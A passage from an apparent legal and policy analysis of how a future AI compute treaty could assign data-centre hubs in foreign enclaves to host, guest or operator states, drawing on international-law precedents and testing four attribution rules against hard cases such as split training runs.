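H has a separate duty not to let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. The leading case began on 22 October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters near Corfu, killing 44 people by Britain's count. Britain accused Albania of conniving with Yugoslavia, but the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) found too little evidence to establish who had laid the mines.

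Albania was still responsible because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The judges based this finding on more than Albania's control of its waters. They had evidence that Albania had been watching the strait closely and that laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, with the nearest one only 500 metres from the shore. When the Court's experts ran a test from a lookout post on a moonless night, they could clearly see and hear a small motor ship without lights.

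The Court allowed a state that can't collect evidence on another state's territory to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the evidence left no room for reasonable doubt. It also held that a state may have to explain what it did to find out about an unlawful act on its territory, and can't just reply that it knew nothing.

But victim states may not collect the evidence by force. Britain swept the strait for mines three weeks after the explosions, without Albania's consent, and argued that it needed the mines as evidence. The Court held that this violated Albanian sovereignty. Likewise, states that suspected a forbidden run in H could not send agents into the hub to copy its logs.

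The case is difficult to apply to compute because a minefield plainly threatens other states' ships, whereas a training run may harm nobody. If G had not joined the treaty, its run would not violate any state's treaty rights, so the *Corfu Channel* duty might not apply to H. The duty would fit much better if the finished model were attacking another country's networks from the hub.

### What H could know about a closed hall

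H might argue that it could not have known about the run because it had promised not to enter the zone. Its nearest equivalent to Albania's lookout posts would be the electricity meter, and H couldn't tell a forbidden run from lawful work by reading it.

H would have to ask G and the operator for an explanation if an engineer reported the run, another government sent a credible warning, or the company announced a model too large to have been trained lawfully. If H did nothing, other states could fairly infer that it had chosen not to find out.

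A host can be responsible for what happens in a building its officials don't enter. In 2002 and 2003, Poland let the CIA run a secret prison at a Polish intelligence base. In *Al Nashiri v Poland* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights thought it unlikely that Polish officials had seen or known exactly what happened inside. It still held Poland responsible, because Poland knew what the site was for and ought to have known that prisoners there faced a serious risk of torture. A data hub has a lawful purpose, so its existence alone would not put H on notice in the same way.

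H could not easily argue that its promise to G had made prevention impossible. Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event prevents compliance, but not if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk. H would have done both by signing the hub agreement.

### Due diligence

A treaty can require a state to look for violations, not only to act on those it already knows about. Under a due-diligence standard, a state must make reasonable efforts to discover and prevent violations, but is not automatically responsible if those efforts fail. A state can breach this kind of duty even when the violation itself is not legally its own act, as the International Court of Justice found in its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica massacre. The court found no proof that Serbia had directed or effectively controlled the killings, so it did not attribute the genocide to Serbia.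 It still held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide, because Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and did nothing to stop them.

The Court based the standard on a state's capacity to influence events, which does not depend on territory. In the extended hub, the standard would require effort from all three states. H could monitor power and deliveries, G could require the operator to report its jobs, and O could regulate the company at its headquarters. But the Court was interpreting only the Genocide Convention, so a compute treaty would need its own duty to prevent forbidden runs.

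Deep-sea mining is a closer parallel to G's position. A company can mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it. In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that the sponsor must pass suitable laws and enforce them, but is not liable for every violation by the company. The Chamber generally held rich and poor sponsors to the same standard, partly to discourage companies from seeking out sponsors "of convenience" with weak rules. An extended hub gives companies the same reason to seek out a lenient guest state.

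The Chamber also recognised a gap in liability, because damage may go uncompensated if the sponsor has met its obligations and the company can't pay. Similarly, the company could complete a forbidden run even if H, G and O all made reasonable efforts to prevent it, and no state would be responsible.

### Several launching states, one register

Space law reduces that gap by making states answer for private companies. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty (1967), a state is responsible for "national activities" in space, including those of companies. The "appropriate" state must authorise and continuously supervise the companies' activities. The treaty doesn't define "appropriate", so copying the word into a compute treaty would bring back the dispute between H, G and O.

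The Liability Convention (1972) is clearer about damage. A launching state is one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. A Japanese satellite launched from New Zealand on an American company's rocket could therefore have three launching states. Each is liable for all the damage the object causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. A state that pays can seek contributions from the others, and the launching states can agree on their shares in advance.

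The Registration Convention (1975), however, requires the launching states to choose one among them to enter the object in its national register and report it to the UN. A compute treaty could likewise make H, G and O all liable for a hub and require them to agree on one state to declare it. An outsider could then bring a claim without first working out which state was at fault.

This method suits an accident much better than a breach of a limit. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada could calculate its clean-up costs, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C\$3 million. A forbidden training run might cause no damage that anyone could measure in money.

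The status of launching state is also permanent. When a Dutch company acquired orbiting satellites in 1998, the Netherlands accepted responsibility for their operation but denied being a launching state. A similar rule for hubs could leave the original guest state liable long after another state's law had replaced its own.

### Japanese chemical weapons in China

The Chemical Weapons Convention divides the work differently for weapons that one state abandoned on another's territory. Japanese forces left large numbers of chemical shells in China at the end of the Second World War. China must declare the weapons on its territory, and Japan must declare that it abandoned them. Japan must also provide the money, experts and facilities to destroy them, and China must cooperate.

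Both states report the weapons, but the state that left them bears the costs. Destruction has still been slow, and the two governments have repeatedly extended the original 2007 deadline. Meanwhile, the danger has remained in China. In August 2003, mustard gas from buried drums killed one person and injured more than 40 others in Qiqihar.

The definition covers only weapons left without the territorial state's consent, so it would not fit a working hub that H had invited in. It might fit chips that remained after the hub agreement ended. H would report them, and G would supply the serial numbers and pay for their removal. Unlike China, which wants the shells removed, H might want to keep the chips and use them, so a treaty would have to require H to leave them switched off until inspectors had settled their status.

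### Caps, shutdowns and sanctions

The table shows how the general rules apply to the run, assuming that H, G and O have all joined a treaty that requires them to prevent forbidden runs.

| Who carried out the run | Responsible for the run itself | Possibly responsible for its own failure |
|---|---|---|
| G's officials in a private hub | G | H, if it knowingly helped or failed to make reasonable efforts |
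| The company, on G's instructions | G | H and O, if they failed to make reasonable efforts |
| The company, on its own initiative | No state | H, G and O, each for its own lack of effort |

None of the general rules would reduce a state's cap after a breach. A treaty could copy the Kyoto Protocol, under which a country that exceeded its emissions target had to make up 1.3 times the excess in the next period. The run exceeded the limit by $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so the deduction would be $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The hub could cover that by shutting down for about 18 hours, which would deter almost no one. A serious penalty would have to remove much more capacity than the breach used. If the treaty deducted it from the cap of the state that had declared the hub, that state could lose capacity because of a run it had no power to prevent.

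The duty to halt a run has to fall on someone who can act within hours. Article 30 requires a responsible state to end a continuing breach, but the operator can stop the run fastest, and H can cut the power if the operator refuses. Where G is responsible, H could defend the power cut as a countermeasure, meaning that H temporarily breaks its own promise in order to make G comply. H must normally call on G to comply and offer to negotiate first, but the articles allow urgent steps to preserve H's rights. They also favour reversible measures, and electricity is easy to restore. If the company acted alone and G had made reasonable efforts, H could not justify the cut this way, so the hub agreement would need a shutdown clause.

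Once the job had finished, it would be too late to stop it. Deleting the model would come closest to restoring the earlier situation, but inspectors could not easily prove that no copies remained.

Countermeasures are also lawful only against a responsible state, and they must be proportionate to the injury. If G's officials carried out a run, other parties could suspend treaty benefits they owed G, but not those they owed H unless H had committed a breach of its own. An exporting state with no obligation to sell chips, however, can refuse new exports without proving that anyone broke the treaty. A ban on shipments to H would stop new chips from reaching G's hub, but it would also deny them to H's other data centres, even though H might have known nothing about the run.

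Sanctions on the company would be more precise. O could fine the company or prosecute its managers if O's law covered training runs abroad. G could withdraw the company's licence to operate the hub. These sanctions would be possible even if the run was not attributable to any state, but the other parties would have to rely on O or G to impose them.

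## Attribution rules a compute treaty could adopt, tested on hard cases

A treaty could prevent many of these disputes by settling in advance which state declares a hub, whose cap it counts toward and who must admit inspectors. It could use a host rule, a guest rule, a workload rule or a split rule.

Researchers have proposed parts of these rules for AI compute in general, but nobody is known to have drafted them for enclaves or tested them on hard cases. The clauses below are therefore illustrative, and the test results are inferred from their wording. As before, H is the host state, G the guest state and O the operator's home state.

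### The host rule

> Each Party shall declare every AI chip on its territory, whoever owns or operates it and whatever law governs it. These chips count toward that Party's cap.

This rule is the easiest to check, because inspectors can compare H's declaration with satellite images, customs records and electricity bills without reading any contracts. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth of that size. The rule also puts the duty on H, which can stop a training run by cutting the power but may not know when one is under way.

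This simple rule would restrict small host states the most. Suppose H has 10,000 H100-equivalents of its own and a cap of 50,000. It could not host the hypothetical hub of 100,000, even if G and O had plenty of room under their caps and H never used the hub. A small state that had already let the hub in would be tempted to leave chips out of its declaration.

Transferable allowances, like those in the adapted CFE treaty, would ease the problem. H would need G to transfer another 60,000 to cover both its own chips and the hub.

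H might also have to declare machines that it can't see. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, notes that a government can claim jurisdiction over a data centre without controlling it. But to count chips, H needs the operator's inventory, not control of the data centre. As the nuclear plants show, a host can get an inventory if it keeps the legal power to demand one.

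### The guest rule

> Each Party shall declare every AI chip in a place where its law applies, including a place abroad where its law applies with the host's consent. The host does not count chips in such a place.

G chose to have its law apply in the hub, and it can use that law to require the operator to get a licence, keep logs and report large runs. A small host could accept hubs without using up its own cap. For a private hub, the rule also matches how statisticians already treat embassies.

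The danger is that companies would look for a lenient guest state. A state with no data centres and a cap of one million H100-equivalents could extend its law to ten hubs of 100,000 each, charge each operator a fee and employ nobody capable of supervising them. The world's total would stay within the caps, because the operators would only be buying that state's unused allowance, but nobody would be monitoring what the chips were used for.

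The treaty could require each guest to show that it can read the operator's logs and order a halt. The law of the sea similarly requires a "genuine link" between a ship and the state whose flag it flies, but governments have never brought a binding test for that link into force. A compute treaty would need to be more specific.

The rule is also hard to check from outside, because satellite images can't show which state's law governs a hub. Inspectors would need the hub agreement, and they might read it differently from G. The law firms that summarised the Saudi draft already disagree about how far the guest's law would apply in an extended hub.

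### The workload rule

> Each Party shall declare AI chips, wherever they are, if its own agencies, or companies based in its territory, decide what those chips run.

If one company directs chips in ten countries, this rule counts them all toward one state's total, and the company gains nothing by moving them. The rule suits a limit on training runs especially well, because the duty falls on the state with the most influence over whoever starts the run.

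*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) both propose regulating cloud companies as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. The first would have these companies check who is renting advanced AI compute, much as banks check their customers. The United States would first align its scheme with partners such as European countries and Japan. Later, an intergovernmental body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, could share information about risks. Neither proposal assigns chips to national caps.

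A cap would need to define more exactly who directs a chip. When a company rents machines, the customer chooses the jobs but the operator can stop them, and the two may be based in different states. If the treaty counted chips toward the operator's state, the American total could be very large. The 2023 proposal estimated that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, each big enough for about 7,000 H100s, and that US technology companies owned most of them. The United States would presumably demand a higher cap before accepting such a rule.

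If the treaty based attribution on customers, providers would have to report on people and companies abroad. *Governing Through the Cloud* predicts that this would raise serious privacy problems between jurisdictions. The US Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after a similar dispute, in which American authorities had trouble getting data that American providers stored in other countries.

Providers could protect privacy by reporting only the size of each job, its site and the customer's home state. Those reports would not show who was really using the compute if the customer was a shell company or if somebody else had the passwords. The host would have no duty to report anything, even though it is best placed to notice unusual activity at the site.

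### The split rule

> 1. A Party with AI chips on its territory shall declare the building that houses them, its power supply and every chip.
> 2. The guest Party shall declare the chips' use. If the guest is not a Party, the operator's home state shall do so.
> 3. These Parties shall name which one of them will count the chips toward its cap. Until they do, the chips count toward the host's cap, or the guest's if the host is not a Party, or the operator's home state's if neither is a Party.
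> 4. Each of these Parties shall admit inspectors and remove any legal barrier to their entry that it controls.

The closest published proposal is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that organisations that own or use large clusters declare ownership and use separately, and it suggests a chip registry as one way to record ownership. It doesn't divide these duties between a host and a guest state, so that part of the rule extends the paper's proposal.

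They do give a good reason for the division. A list of chips is much less sensitive than a record of use, which in their scheme would include a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), its data and its training code. H could therefore receive the full list of chips without seeing G's or the operator's secrets.

Inspectors could also check the two declarations against each other. Suppose H's meter shows the hypothetical hub running at full power for 30 days. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, the chips would perform about $1.03 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If the jobs that G declared added up to only $6 \times 10^{25}$, the gap would be enough for 42 runs at the limit in MIRI's drafts. The machines might have been working inefficiently, but inspectors would know to ask about the gap.

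Baker and colleagues suggest that reporting duties could also help assign blame. A cloud provider or host government can often be expected to notice a violation before an international body does, so its failure to report one could indicate complicity. In an enclave, this reasoning should apply only to what each state can observe. H's silence about a secret delivery of chips would look suspicious, but its silence about a training run in a closed hall might not.

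The obvious drawback is complexity, since three governments would share the work and each could blame another for a mistake. Paragraph 3 at least keeps the chips counted in one total during a dispute. H's share is also fairly simple, since it needs customs officers and meter readers more than AI specialists.

The burden on small hosts would depend mostly on the threshold. Baker and colleagues' scheme applies only when thousands of AI chips are in use for several months, which would exempt nearly every data embassy, whereas MIRI's drafts would cover even a single modern rack. A treaty could use a low threshold for listing chips and a higher one for declaring their use.

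### Six hard cases

The table assumes that O has joined the treaty and, unless otherwise stated, that the extended hub has 100,000 H100-equivalents. A rule works if exactly one party counts the chips and inspectors can check the count. In the last case, someone must also be able to see the whole training run.

| Case | Host rule | Guest rule | Workload rule | Split rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G is not a party | Partly works: H counts the chips, but G may keep inspectors out | Fails: no party has to declare the hub | Partly works: O counts the chips, but G may keep inspectors out | Partly works: H counts the chips and O declares their use, but G may refuse entry |
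| H is not a party | Fails: no party has to declare the hub | Partly works: G counts the chips, but H may refuse visas | Partly works: O counts the chips, but H may refuse visas | Partly works: G counts the chips, but no host declaration exists to check against |
| A virtual hub serves customers from forty states | Works | Fails: forty states' laws govern the content and none of them governs the chips | Fails for the count if customers direct the chips, because their shares keep changing | Works if only large jobs need a use declaration |
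| The hub is one hall of a shared building | Works if G consents to entry | Partly works: H and G may both count a server that moves between halls, or both miss it | Partly works: tenants can use machines in both halls, so the count changes with each rental | Works if H's list shows which hall each chip is in |
| H ends the agreement, and privileges run on for up to 120 days | Partly works: H counts the chips throughout, but may be unable to enter | Fails: H and G can dispute whose law applies, and the chips later jump to H's total | Fails if H takes over the machines, because control changes without notice | Works if the choice of state and the consent to inspection outlast the agreement |
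| A training run is split between two enclaves | Fails: each host can see only its own half | Fails unless both hubs have the same guest | Works if the company reports the run honestly | Works if both use declarations carry the same run number |

The split rule is the only one that never fails outright, partly because its text includes fallbacks. The host rule is much shorter and would work almost as well for a cap on capacity if states could transfer allowances. But it isn't enough for a limit on training runs, because it doesn't require anyone to declare what the chips are used for.

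**States outside the treaty.** The guest rule would reward G for staying outside the treaty, because no cap would cover the hubs under its law. The workload rule would have the same effect on a private hub, where G directs the machines itself. The host and split rules would still count both kinds of hub in H's total, but none of the four rules could oblige G to admit inspectors.

Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a trilateral agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent and suggest a similar arrangement with Taiwan for AI, because it makes most of the world's AI chips. A trilateral agreement might also help with a single hub, since G, H and the verification body could sign one without G having to join the compute treaty or accept a cap of its own.

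A host outside the treaty is harder to deal with because H controls the border, the road and the power supply. Baker and colleagues identify the same problem for AI agreements generally. They want commitments from every state that hosts large-scale compute, since any of them could misuse the chips or rent them to a party. They suggest measures such as export controls and energy policies that keep AI hardware in cooperative states. For enclaves, the simplest safeguard would be to bar parties from sending chips to a hub until H has signed an inspection agreement.

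**Forty customer states.** Suppose a virtual hub has 20,000 H100-equivalents and customers from forty states. Each state's customers use 500 on average, but their busiest days differ. If every state declared its own peak, and each peak was three times the average, the declarations would total 60,000. Under the host rule, only H would make a declaration, and it would declare 20,000.

Use declarations could still overwhelm the provider if the reporting threshold were too low. MIRI's drafts set it at $10^{22}$ FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week by Scher and colleagues' figures. If customers trained models on groups of 16 chips, the hub could produce about 1,250 reportable runs a week. Raising the threshold to $10^{23}$ FLOP would cut that to about 125. At either threshold, the provider could file the reports because it is incorporated in H and knows which customer rented the machines.

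**A shared building.** The boundary around a hub determines which law applies, but technicians can move servers across it. Suppose G counts its hall on Monday and H counts the rest of the building on Tuesday. A server that leaves G's hall on Monday night will be on both lists, and one that enters G's hall that night will be on neither. Under the guest rule, G and H would have to count at the same moment or stop all server movement until both had finished.

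Disconnecting the two halls wouldn't make them separate clusters under MIRI's drafts, because they would still be in the same place. The drafts also advise states to avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated computers, although Scher and colleagues concede that this isn't strictly necessary. A better precaution would be a separate electricity meter for each hall, so that H's power figures match the area covered by G's use declaration.

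**The end of a hub agreement.** If privileges outlasted the agreement by 120 days, the hypothetical hub could perform about $4.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in that time, enough for 410 runs at the limit in MIRI's drafts. G would be losing interest in a hub it was about to leave, and H might still be unable to enter.

The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website has a useful rule for this period. If the treaty's agency can't get enough assurance about how somebody is using AI chips, the chips must be switched off, and inspectors or another approved method must confirm that they stay off. The rule applies regardless of which state declared the chips. An operator that wanted to keep serving its customers during the wind-down would have a strong reason to cooperate.

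Under the host rule, H's total would already include the chips when G's law lapsed. Under the guest rule, H might refuse to acknowledge that the hub agreement had ended until it had found room in its total for another 100,000 H100-equivalents.

**A split training run.** Suppose O's company trains a model with $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. It does the first half in a hub in H, then sends the model to a hub in another country with a different guest for the second half. Each half uses $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so each hub stays below the limit of $10^{24}$.

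MIRI's drafts may forbid this even without a special clause. If the work in the second hub continues the same run, the total exceeds the training limit. If it is a new run on a model that has already finished its initial training, it counts as post-training, which has a limit of only $10^{23}$. (The commentary by Scher and colleagues suggests that this lower limit is mainly for models older than the treaty.) Either way, the company breaks a limit, but to prove it, somebody has to connect the work in the two hubs.

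One way to find such runs is to investigate jobs well below the limit. If a company divides a run larger than $T$ among $n$ sites, at least one site must perform more than

$$\frac{T}{n}$$

so an alert at $T/2$ will catch any forbidden run that uses only two hubs. Baker and colleagues propose halving thresholds for a related reason, because a violator could divide its activity between declared and undeclared uses. MIRI's reporting level is a hundredth of its limit, so a company would need more than a hundred sites to keep every part of a forbidden run unreported. The verification body could also compare the training code in the reports from the two hubs, though the company might disguise it.

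The web draft would let the agency limit the speed of connections between chips or out of a data centre. This could stop two distant hubs from training the same model at the same time. It would do little against a company that trained it at one hub and then the other, because a one-terabyte model file takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit a second.

### What a hosting agreement could include before any treaty

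H and G could prepare for a treaty by adding three terms to the bilateral agreement that sets up a private or extended hub. For a virtual hub, H could attach the same terms to its approval of the provider.

The terms could take effect only when a compute treaty entered into force. Governments should find them easier to accept now than later, because neither H nor G yet knows which will be short of room under a future cap.

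**A named declaring state.** The agreement could require G to declare the hub if both governments join a treaty, and if only one joins, require that government to declare it. That choice would not bind other states, and the treaty might adopt the host rule instead. The agreement should therefore require G to transfer enough of its allowance to H to cover the hub if the treaty counts the chips in H's total.

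It should limit the hub's capacity in H100-equivalents as well as the number of chips. If the operator replaced 100,000 H100s with as many Blackwell chips, each worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents, the hub's capacity would grow to 250,000 H100-equivalents. Whichever state had agreed to count the hub would then have to find room for another 150,000.

**The zone could have a chip register that both governments can read.** It could contain the same details as the one in MIRI's drafts, but the operator could update it within a few days of installing or removing a machine, instead of waiting for a 90-day deadline. Every change would leave a record. Even for 100,000 chips, the list would fit in an ordinary spreadsheet. In Saudi Arabia, it could be attached to the register of hubs that O'Connell describes.

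G might worry that the register would show H exactly what it could seize in a crisis. H's customs officers would see most of that information anyway when the chips arrived. Baker and colleagues consider a similar fear, that an enemy could use lists of data centres to choose military targets. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

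**Advance consent to inspection.** An effective waiver of inviolability should name the treaty it serves, which is impossible before the treaty exists. G could instead consent to inspections by any body that verifies compute limits under a treaty that H or G has joined, and promise to add the treaty's name within 60 days of its entry into force. This consent would fill the main gap that all four rules leave when G stays outside the treaty, because it would apply even if only H joined. The operator's agreement needs a matching duty to admit inspectors, or the operator could refuse a visit that G had consented to.

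H and G could try this without waiting for international inspectors, by jointly checking a random sample of servers against the register once a year. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes for verification technology, much of which nobody has yet built or tested under pressure. A hub where the two governments already counted the chips together would be a good place to test power sensors or devices that monitor traffic between chips.

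All three terms should continue after the hub agreement ends, until the chips have left the country or H has declared them as its own. Until then, the operator should have to keep the register current, and switch the chips off if it stops updating the register.
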